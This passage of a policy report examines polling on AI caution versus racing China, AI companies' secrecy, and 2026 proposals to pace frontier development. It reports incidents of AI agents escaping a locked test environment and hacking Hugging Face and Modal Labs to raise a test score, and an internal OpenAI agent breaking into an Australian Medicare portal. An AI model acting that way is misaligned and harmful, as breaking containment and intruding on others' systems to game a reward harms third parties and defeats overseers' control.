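The wording clearly matters in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The first question described caution as a way to keep dangerous tools from America's enemies, which gave voters who feared China a good reason to choose it. The other question offered a decisive advantage over China as the reward for racing. Support for caution was much lower on that question, at 50%, but only 23% chose to race, and the rest chose neither.

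Fox's results were about the same whether the alternative to caution was innovation or staying ahead of China. If naming China persuaded many people, more would probably have chosen speed in December. The comparison is rough because Fox also changed how it described caution, and "protecting the public" is hard to oppose.

The AI Policy Institute wants AI developed more slowly, which is a reason to be wary of its questions. But Fox found about as much caution, and it has no obvious interest in that result. A bigger problem is that "careful" sounds like a virtue, and few people will tell an interviewer they prefer to be careless. Respondents could choose the careful option without expecting America to lose anything.

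Change Research came closer to testing the race argument by telling respondents that stricter AI rules might give China the lead. A majority of the 2,702 registered voters it surveyed between 3 and 7 April 2026 still preferred stricter rules. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them. This is good evidence that voters reject the version of the race argument that politicians use against AI laws. It is weaker evidence about slowing frontier development, because respondents could have taken "stricter rules" to mean laws on privacy or children's safety, and could have hoped that the US would keep its lead anyway.

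The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others worried about AI, commissioned a poll that found more support for AI guardrails than for leading China in technology. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes this as a disconnect between voters and policymakers. But the level of support for each goal does not show which one people would give up for the other.

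Support for a pause also varies with the wording of the question. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proven it safe. Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI, but a stop would sound much more permanent than a pause. After the 2023 open letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI development, depending on the wording. According to China Brief, the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% support when it told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than a thousand. Other differences between the surveys may explain part of that gap.

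### An experiment on hearing the race argument

A poll cannot show whether the race argument changes anyone's mind, because people who already want to race may be more inclined to believe it. The Center for the Governance of AI tested this in 2018 with an experiment on 2,000 American adults, which it published in January 2019. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. The researchers then divided people at random into four groups of about 500 and gave three of them a further message:

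- *Nationalist message:* American military and technology leaders wanted more investment in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, which compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- *War-risk message:* the race could lead both countries to deploy military AI that they did not understand or could not control, and cause a catastrophe. It quoted Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
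- *Common-humanity message:* this gave the same warning about military AI but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could do good if people managed it well.

The researchers asked all respondents whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table combines strong and moderate answers. The remaining respondents were neutral, did not know or skipped the question.

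| Message | Invest more in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| No further message | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risk | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment. Support was slightly lower among people who had read it, but the difference was too small to mean much. The researchers found a clear effect only for the war-risk message. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", a figure that is easy to misread.

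The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points. The 27% figure appears to describe the fall in the average answer, on a scale from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". If "don't know" is counted as the overall average, the published answers give an average of about 0.61 without a message and 0.45 with the war-risk message. The difference of 0.17 is about 27% of 0.61, but about 4% of the whole scale. The message mostly weakened strong support and increased opposition.

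Even that effect may be partly luck. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. But the researchers compared three messages on two statements, and with six comparisons the chance of at least one such result by luck could be as high as 9%. The common-humanity message also casts doubt on the effect, because it contained the same warning about war as the war-risk message but barely changed support for military investment. Perhaps Musk's talk of a world war frightened people more than Hawking's words did.

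The design also makes it hard to tell how much race framing matters, because even the people who received no further message had read a description of an arms race. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding an argument for racing to that description, which was small.

Survey results from the Center for the Governance of AI help explain why majorities can want both leadership and caution. Whether people wanted more military AI was almost unrelated to whether they wanted to cooperate with China, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean the two answers were exact opposites and 0 that they were unrelated. Among people who had read a message about the risk of war, the correlation was −0.12, so they were slightly more likely to treat the policies as alternatives. The researchers concluded that people might need to hear explicitly that military investment could make cooperation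 harder.

This research was done more than four years before the 2023 open letter, and its questions were about military AI, not slowing frontier models. Nobody appears to have published a newer experiment that randomly exposes people to the race argument and then asks about a slowdown. Such an experiment could describe the same pause to everyone but tell one group that China would carry on, another that China would pause too, and a third nothing about China. The differences in support would show how much people's opposition to a pause depends on what they expect China to do.

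### Opinion in China

Chinese people seem to want AI regulation at least as much as Americans do, which makes it harder to believe that their government would never accept limits. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Average support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the US, though these averages don't show whether a majority in any country supports it.

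The study, published in July 2026, also included a *conjoint experiment*, in which people repeatedly choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. In China the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

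Respondents in most of the countries preferred international rules. The exceptions were China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. Any agreement to slow down would need these two countries most. The Fox poll of May 2026 also found Americans split, with 51% wanting to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. Neither survey included a question about an agreement with China to limit frontier models, and a person might accept such an agreement while distrusting international regulation in general.

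Two surveys also found much more support for regulating AI than for pausing its development. In April 2024, China Brief's researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. Of these students, 85% said the government should regulate AI, but only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. In an earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, 91% wanted compulsory safety and ethics rules for large models used in public services, but only 27% supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause on all research into large models.

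The students were nonetheless open to working with America. Sixty-one percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries. They were also less afraid of AI than many Americans are. Eighty percent thought it would do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it might eventually threaten the human race. If the two governments' fears differed as much, a pause would be harder to sustain.

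These students are not typical of China, and some may have hidden their real opinions. They gave their WeChat names to receive payment, and their answers on regulation and cooperation matched official policy. National surveys also find optimism about AI in China. According to Asterisk, Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Asterisk suggests that this enthusiasm may partly be a fear of being left behind, in a country where people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s. People who feel that way might resist a slowdown even if AI worried them.

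### From opinion to policy

American policy has not followed these polls very closely. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach to AI fits public preferences less well than the European or Chinese approach, even among Americans. They also found that respondents with high incomes, more education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first than others did. Politicians who mostly meet such people might underestimate how cautious the public is.

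Still, the gap between opinion and policy does not show that the race argument caused it. Governments often do not do what voters want, because lobbyists resist, Congress is divided or the issue decides few votes. Officials may also know something about China that the public does not. Evidence that opinion mattered would have to come from the decisions themselves, such as legislators changing their votes after seeing polls from their own districts.

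No pollster appears to have asked whether Americans think less of a politician who wants to slow AI down. The answer would bear directly on the claim that the race argument makes caution look like weakness. Answers to the forced-choice questions suggest that most voters would not object to caution itself. But a politician who expects opponents to call him soft on China may keep quiet even if most of his voters agree with him.

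## What AI companies and governments keep secret, and why

If rivalry between states rewards secrecy, we would expect AI companies to have disclosed less as the rivalry grew. We would also expect them or their governments to have had foreign competitors in mind when they withheld information. Researchers have measured disclosure since 2023, and companies have explained some of their decisions to withhold.

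### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities check whether each company discloses 100 items of information about its main model, such as how much data and compute went into it and how the company tested it for risks, and give one point for each item disclosed. Two researchers score every item separately, and the company can then dispute the result.

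| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In the first edition of the index, even the best companies scored only 47 to 54 points, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average then rose sharply and fell back almost as far, but much of this movement comes from changes in method, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes. In 2023 the researchers counted only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 items. In 2025 they introduced 55 new items, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged.

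Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the compute and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Fewer companies described the stages of their training. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Rivalry with China does not explain the scores very well. Midjourney, which makes an image generator and has little part in that rivalry, tied with xAI for the lowest score, 14. The French company Mistral lost 37 points in a year, more than any American company. Wan and colleagues suggest three reasons for secrecy, none of which depends on rivalry with China: copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data (Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one), companies see their spending on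 compute as a competitive advantage, and publishing a model's risks could invite lawsuits.

IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything. But IBM reported that the model cost about $10 million to build, and a description of it would be worth much less to a competitor than one of OpenAI's best model. Companies are most secretive about what a competitor would most want to know. On average they disclosed 27% of the items about the resources used to build a model, compared with 49% of the items about its distribution and use.

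### Reasons for withholding

Specific decisions are better evidence of motives than an average score is. The table groups seven of them by the reason the developer (in one case, its staff) gave.

| What the developer withheld | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI built GPT-4 (2023) | Competition, and the safety implications of large models | Commercial advantage and safety |
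| The raw reasoning of OpenAI's o1 (2024) | Competitive advantage, users' experience, and the option of monitoring the reasoning | Partly commercial advantage |
| Some Google DeepMind research papers (reported in 2025) | Keeping Google's lead in generative AI | Commercial advantage |
| Public access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos (April 2026) | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws | Prevention of misuse |
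| Public access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind (April 2026) | Biosecurity | Prevention of misuse |
| Full answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 to some users (June 2026) | Suspected attempts to copy the model | Protection against distillation |
| All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | A US government order | State request |

Commercial reasons for secrecy are the hardest to separate from national ones. A *raw reasoning trace* is the text that a model writes while working through a problem, before it gives its answer. Traces are especially useful for distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's output, because the weaker model can learn from the steps as well as the result. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid o1's traces, and it would have had reason to hide them from Google even if DeepSeek had never existed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google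 DeepMind could hold back "strategic" research papers for six months, a delay that keeps them from American rivals such as OpenAI as well as Chinese ones such as Alibaba.

Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index kept the weights of their main model private. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so they can no longer stop a criminal from using it. They also can't stop a competitor from selling it. A company worried about misuse and a company worried about revenue would therefore both keep their weights private.

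### The security case for secrecy

Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos is the best evidence that withholding a model can protect people. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could look for flaws in their own software. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have found many of those flaws before anyone fixed them.

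Restricting access works only for a limited time. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that as many defenders as possible need these tools, even if some attackers get them too, because adversaries will eventually have similar models. Outsiders had reportedly already gained access to restricted models. Most software belongs to organisations that will never be on a list of 50 partners, and they remain exposed while the restrictions last.

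Distillation is a more direct reason for secrecy towards foreign laboratories. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company that has spent billions on a model has reason to stop this, and so does a government that wants to keep its country's lead.

But a hidden defence can mislead honest users. Anthropic secretly restricted Fable 5's answers to people it suspected of trying to replicate the model, and apologised on 11 June after this became known. A wrongly suspected researcher could have mistaken the restricted answers for the model's best, which would invalidate an outside safety test.

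Theft of the weights would be worse than distillation, because the thief would get the model itself instead of an imitation. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions. This makes economic sense, because a company will pay for only as much security as its own losses justify, and the theft of a dangerous model would also harm people who are not the company's customers or shareholders.

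People who want to slow AI down have as much reason to want protection against theft as people who want to race. A company that holds back a dangerous model achieves little if someone can steal it. A government will also more readily accept a slower pace if it is confident that a rival cannot take its companies' work.

Companies can protect their weights without keeping everything else secret. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies described how they guard the weights against theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both had cited security when they declined to disclose other items. A company can say that it limits which employees can access the weights without explaining how to get past those limits.

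### The order to cut off foreigners

On 13 June 2026, two days after Anthropic's apology, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order treated foreigners differently from Americans, as one would expect if national rivalry were behind it. But the stated concern was that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, which Americans could do just as well. The department was using its export powers, which apply to foreigners, so the order's focus on them may reflect the limits of the law more than what officials feared. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* raises another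 possibility, that the administration was pressuring Anthropic, which had tried to restrict how the Pentagon used its models.

David Sacks used the race argument against the order, warning that slowing releases cedes ground to China, according to Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became A National Security Liability*. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, though Anthropic still limits Mythos 5 to approved users. As with chips, fear of China can evidently be used to justify either keeping a model from foreigners or selling it to them quickly.

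### Secret tests and military contracts

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials use a classified test of cybersecurity capabilities to decide which models qualify. The White House finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

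A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the secret US framework for evaluating AI. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that the large companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not. A lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, Britain and other allies could lose the chance to test American models before release.

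There is a good argument for keeping part of this secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that early access gives the government a head start in cyber defence and attack, which it would want to keep private anyway. Published test questions could also help a developer train a model to pass without making it any safer. These reasons apply to the questions and the flaws that testers find, but hardly to the rules about which companies must submit a model and what happens if it fails. Those rules could be published without revealing the questions.

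The White House has not said that it is hiding the framework from China. Companies have their own reasons to talk privately with officials. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were proposing safety measures partly to keep their federal contracts.

In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but outsiders know little about what soldiers and intelligence officers do with the models. One dispute over their use did become public. Anthropic wanted to forbid the use of its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the department's terms,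 few people would have known about the disagreement.

### Chinese limits on researchers' travel

In China, the link between rivalry and secrecy is clearer. Government agencies have told some founders, executives and researchers at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they need permission to travel abroad. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but seldom by people at private firms. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said that a key aim was to prevent technology leaks. In 2025 the authorities had only advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

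The restrictions grew in September 2026. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, according to a Bloomberg report cited by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. That month China also announced exit bans on people it considered a danger to its industrial security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

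China may have other motives for limiting travel. Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. A government that wants to keep successful companies and engineers at home has reason to restrict travel even if the travelers carry no secrets. The unnamed sources said the travel limits were not necessarily connected with Manus, and the industry ministry did not answer questions.

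Keeping engineers from attending foreign conferences harms safety, whatever the motive. They have fewer chances to tell colleagues abroad what worries them about their own models, and foreigners who doubt those worries have fewer chances to find out whether the engineers are sincere.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Chinese companies compete by giving models away, which is the main evidence against a simple link between rivalry and secrecy. In April 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek released its V4 models. R&D World reports that DeepSeek also made a 75% discount on its V4-Pro service permanent, cutting the price to $0.87 per million output *tokens* (pieces of words). OpenAI charged $30 for the same amount from GPT-5.5.

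A company that trails its competitors has less to lose from publishing its model's weights than the leader does. OpenAI can charge a high price because its customers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere, and it would lose that advantage if it published the weights. A company whose model is somewhat worse could not charge as much anyway. Publishing brings it users, some of whom will improve the model or build products that depend on it, and puts pressure on the leader's prices.

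Chinese companies have further reasons to release their models openly. They are short of chips, and customers who run a model on their own computers don't use the company's chips. Foreign customers who would never send data to China may also be willing to run a Chinese model on their own computers, though the US Commerce Department and Navy have blocked DeepSeek on their devices. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that publishing earns engineers respect and helps attract talent.

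These reasons would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Business Standard describes reports that China's commerce ministry has met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models, and that legal scholars have considered a law that could keep such models in China or bar their public release. American companies behave similarly. For example, Google publishes its Gemma models but sells access to its stronger Gemini models.

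Companies that release their models' weights can also keep a lot secret. DeepSeek scored only 32 in the 2025 transparency index and Alibaba 26. Both disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about the design of their models, and DeepSeek also disclosed more than those two about its compute. But neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba earned any points for monitoring after release, which includes how a company reports security incidents. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's model, but they cannot find out from DeepSeek what has gone wrong when people used it.

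Secrecy can also protect everyone else only until a follower publishes. If an open model with the same abilities appeared a year after Mythos, Anthropic's restraint would have given software companies a valuable year to repair flaws in their products. That protection would end on the day of publication, much as one refusal in Paris ended Szilard's pact in 1939.

### The delayed notice to Australia

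Transparency scores and open weights concern released models. Outsiders usually know nothing about the models that companies use only internally. In 2026, one of these internal models broke into a government computer system.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get private data from one agency, it hacked into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament:

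| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

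The agent saw unpublished statistics and the names of internal files, but the portal held no personal records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. OpenAI attributed the delay between finding and reporting the breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

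There is no evidence that rivalry with China caused the delay. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs, so the first 54 days may reflect how much it had to search. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, but organisations often report breaches late for ordinary reasons. Services Australia itself took 50 days or more to tell the regulator about 117 of the 165 breaches it reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to an auditor's report cited in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Fear of embarrassment or legal trouble could also explain OpenAI's delay, though nobody has shown that either did.

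Whatever its cause, the delay kept the Australian government unaware of the intrusion, because its security agencies had not detected it and it depended on the company responsible to report it. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). A regulator in that position cannot judge how often internal models misbehave, because it sees only the cases that companies find and choose to report.

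Security was a good reason to tell Services Australia about the flaw at once and not to publish it until the agency had closed the portal, since others could have used it. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of an incident involving a flaw that others could have found, while the people who could fix it did not know about it.

The government was also reluctant to publicise the breach. On 18 September the official in charge of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it "without mutual agreement". His colleagues were worried because OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents under a new policy. According to press reports they had read, the company would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If the 12 business days had run from 12 August, the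 public would have known about the Medicare breach by 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

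## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

In 2026, several AI agents, including the one that hacked the Medicare portal, escaped from tests and got into other people's computers. After the most serious of these incidents, the heads of America's leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow, and officials in Washington and Beijing had to respond to a specific proposal. If rivals always behaved as the race argument assumes, no company would have stopped work before its competitors, and neither government would have accepted any limit.

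### Anthropic's change of policy in February

Companies were already applying to one another the reasoning that the race argument applies to China. Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

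The old promise depended only on whether the safeguards were good enough. Under the new policy, the size of the lead matters too, so Anthropic could continue development without adequate safeguards in a close contest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is when developers are most tempted to cut corners on safety. Anthropic had some reason for the change, since a company that stops alone may only make room for a less careful one, and Congress had passed no law requiring the others to stop.

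### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

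A week later, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Chief executives and chief scientists were among the signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. He considered it the most important open letter in years.

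Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The race argument has little force against a request for such tools, because a government can work out how to verify an agreement without giving up any of its lead. Officials who refuse to slow down because China might cheat should be especially interested in better ways to detect cheating.

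Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, better checking would not be enough, because somebody would also have to penalise the companies that raced.

### The companies' pauses

Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI gave more detail in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause, which the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Much of this training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success.

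| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in new safeguards |

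No law or agreement required these pauses, and neither company waited for its competitors to stop. The pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that some restraint is possible despite competition.

The August pauses are weaker evidence that a company would slow down to avoid a more distant danger. A company whose agents have just hacked outsiders has ordinary reasons to stop, since another breach could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. In RAND's model, the harm from haste falls equally on both sides. Here much of it fell on the company that had been careless, so a pause could be in its interest even if every competitor carried on. The pauses were also short and covered only part of each company's training. Two weeks is a small part of the American lead, which David Sacks put at six to nine months.

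Anthropic stopped some of its training six months after dropping its promise to pause, so it evidently could stop without it. Keeping the promise might still have given competitors some assurance that Anthropic would stop again.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the whole industry slow the rate at which it improves its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors and, as a result, had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the danger from a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

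Amodei thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models, he argued, are good subjects for that research. If slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it well, they could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

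1. *Embedded evaluators:* each frontier company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. *Democratic coordination:* companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements might break competition law, so the companies would need help from their governments.
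3. *Global coordination:* the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

He made this conditional on democracies keeping their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", because they could not pace development safely without it and losing it would be a serious risk to national security, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He therefore wanted America to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic had already argued, in a paper on who would lead in AI by 2028, that democracies must lead and should stop making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

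The best-known advocate of slowing down accepted much of the race argument. Qi reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down. He differed from advocates of racing mainly in thinking that America could slow down and stay ahead if it also slowed China.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, or why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also questions the assumption that America would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

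### Whether a longer lead would help

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, applied Roussel and colleagues' model to Amodei's plan and classed it as "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops racing once it fears a catastrophe enough, and restricting its chips does not increase that fear. The columnist counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

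The model's formulas partly support Amodei's condition and partly count against it, because a longer American lead would make it easier for America to hold back but harder for China. With a lead of 0.2 and the settings used earlier, the leader does best to pause against a racing follower only if *C*, the cost of losing control, is at least 1.35. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader does best to pause whatever *C* is. But the follower will then join the pause only if *C* is at least about 4.1, up from 3.56, because it would have only about a 2% chance of winning if both paused.

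The plan also has a verification problem. Amodei's global step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modeled on SALT's missile limits. The columnist objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. He cites the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

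Embedded evaluators could tell whether a data centre was training a new model. They would help enforce limits between American companies, which compete commercially but are subject to the same government. Using them between America and China would raise the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

### Support from competitors

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised to give independent evaluators access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman and Musk did not endorse the whole plan. Altman's promise covered only evaluators'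 access, and neither he nor Musk said how much slower his company would go.

Many people suspected a commercial motive, as Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share offering. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning that competition and might gain if everyone slowed down. He did not think the industry should police itself.

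Self-interest could explain why the leading company wanted a slower race, but it explains less well why competitors agreed, unless they hoped to catch up while Anthropic slowed down or thought they would lose nothing by agreeing. The pauses in August are better evidence of sincerity than any of these statements, because the companies lost time by pausing.

### The replies from Washington

Trump rejected the proposal within days. He said that whoever wins AI wins, called fear of AI a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responded by citing the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

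Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman tried a different appeal, telling Trump he could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because of China and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies should be accountable for what they create but that America had to stay ahead. If China took the lead, he said, "nothing else would matter". This is the winner-takes-all case in Roussel and colleagues' model, where restraint is hardest to justify.

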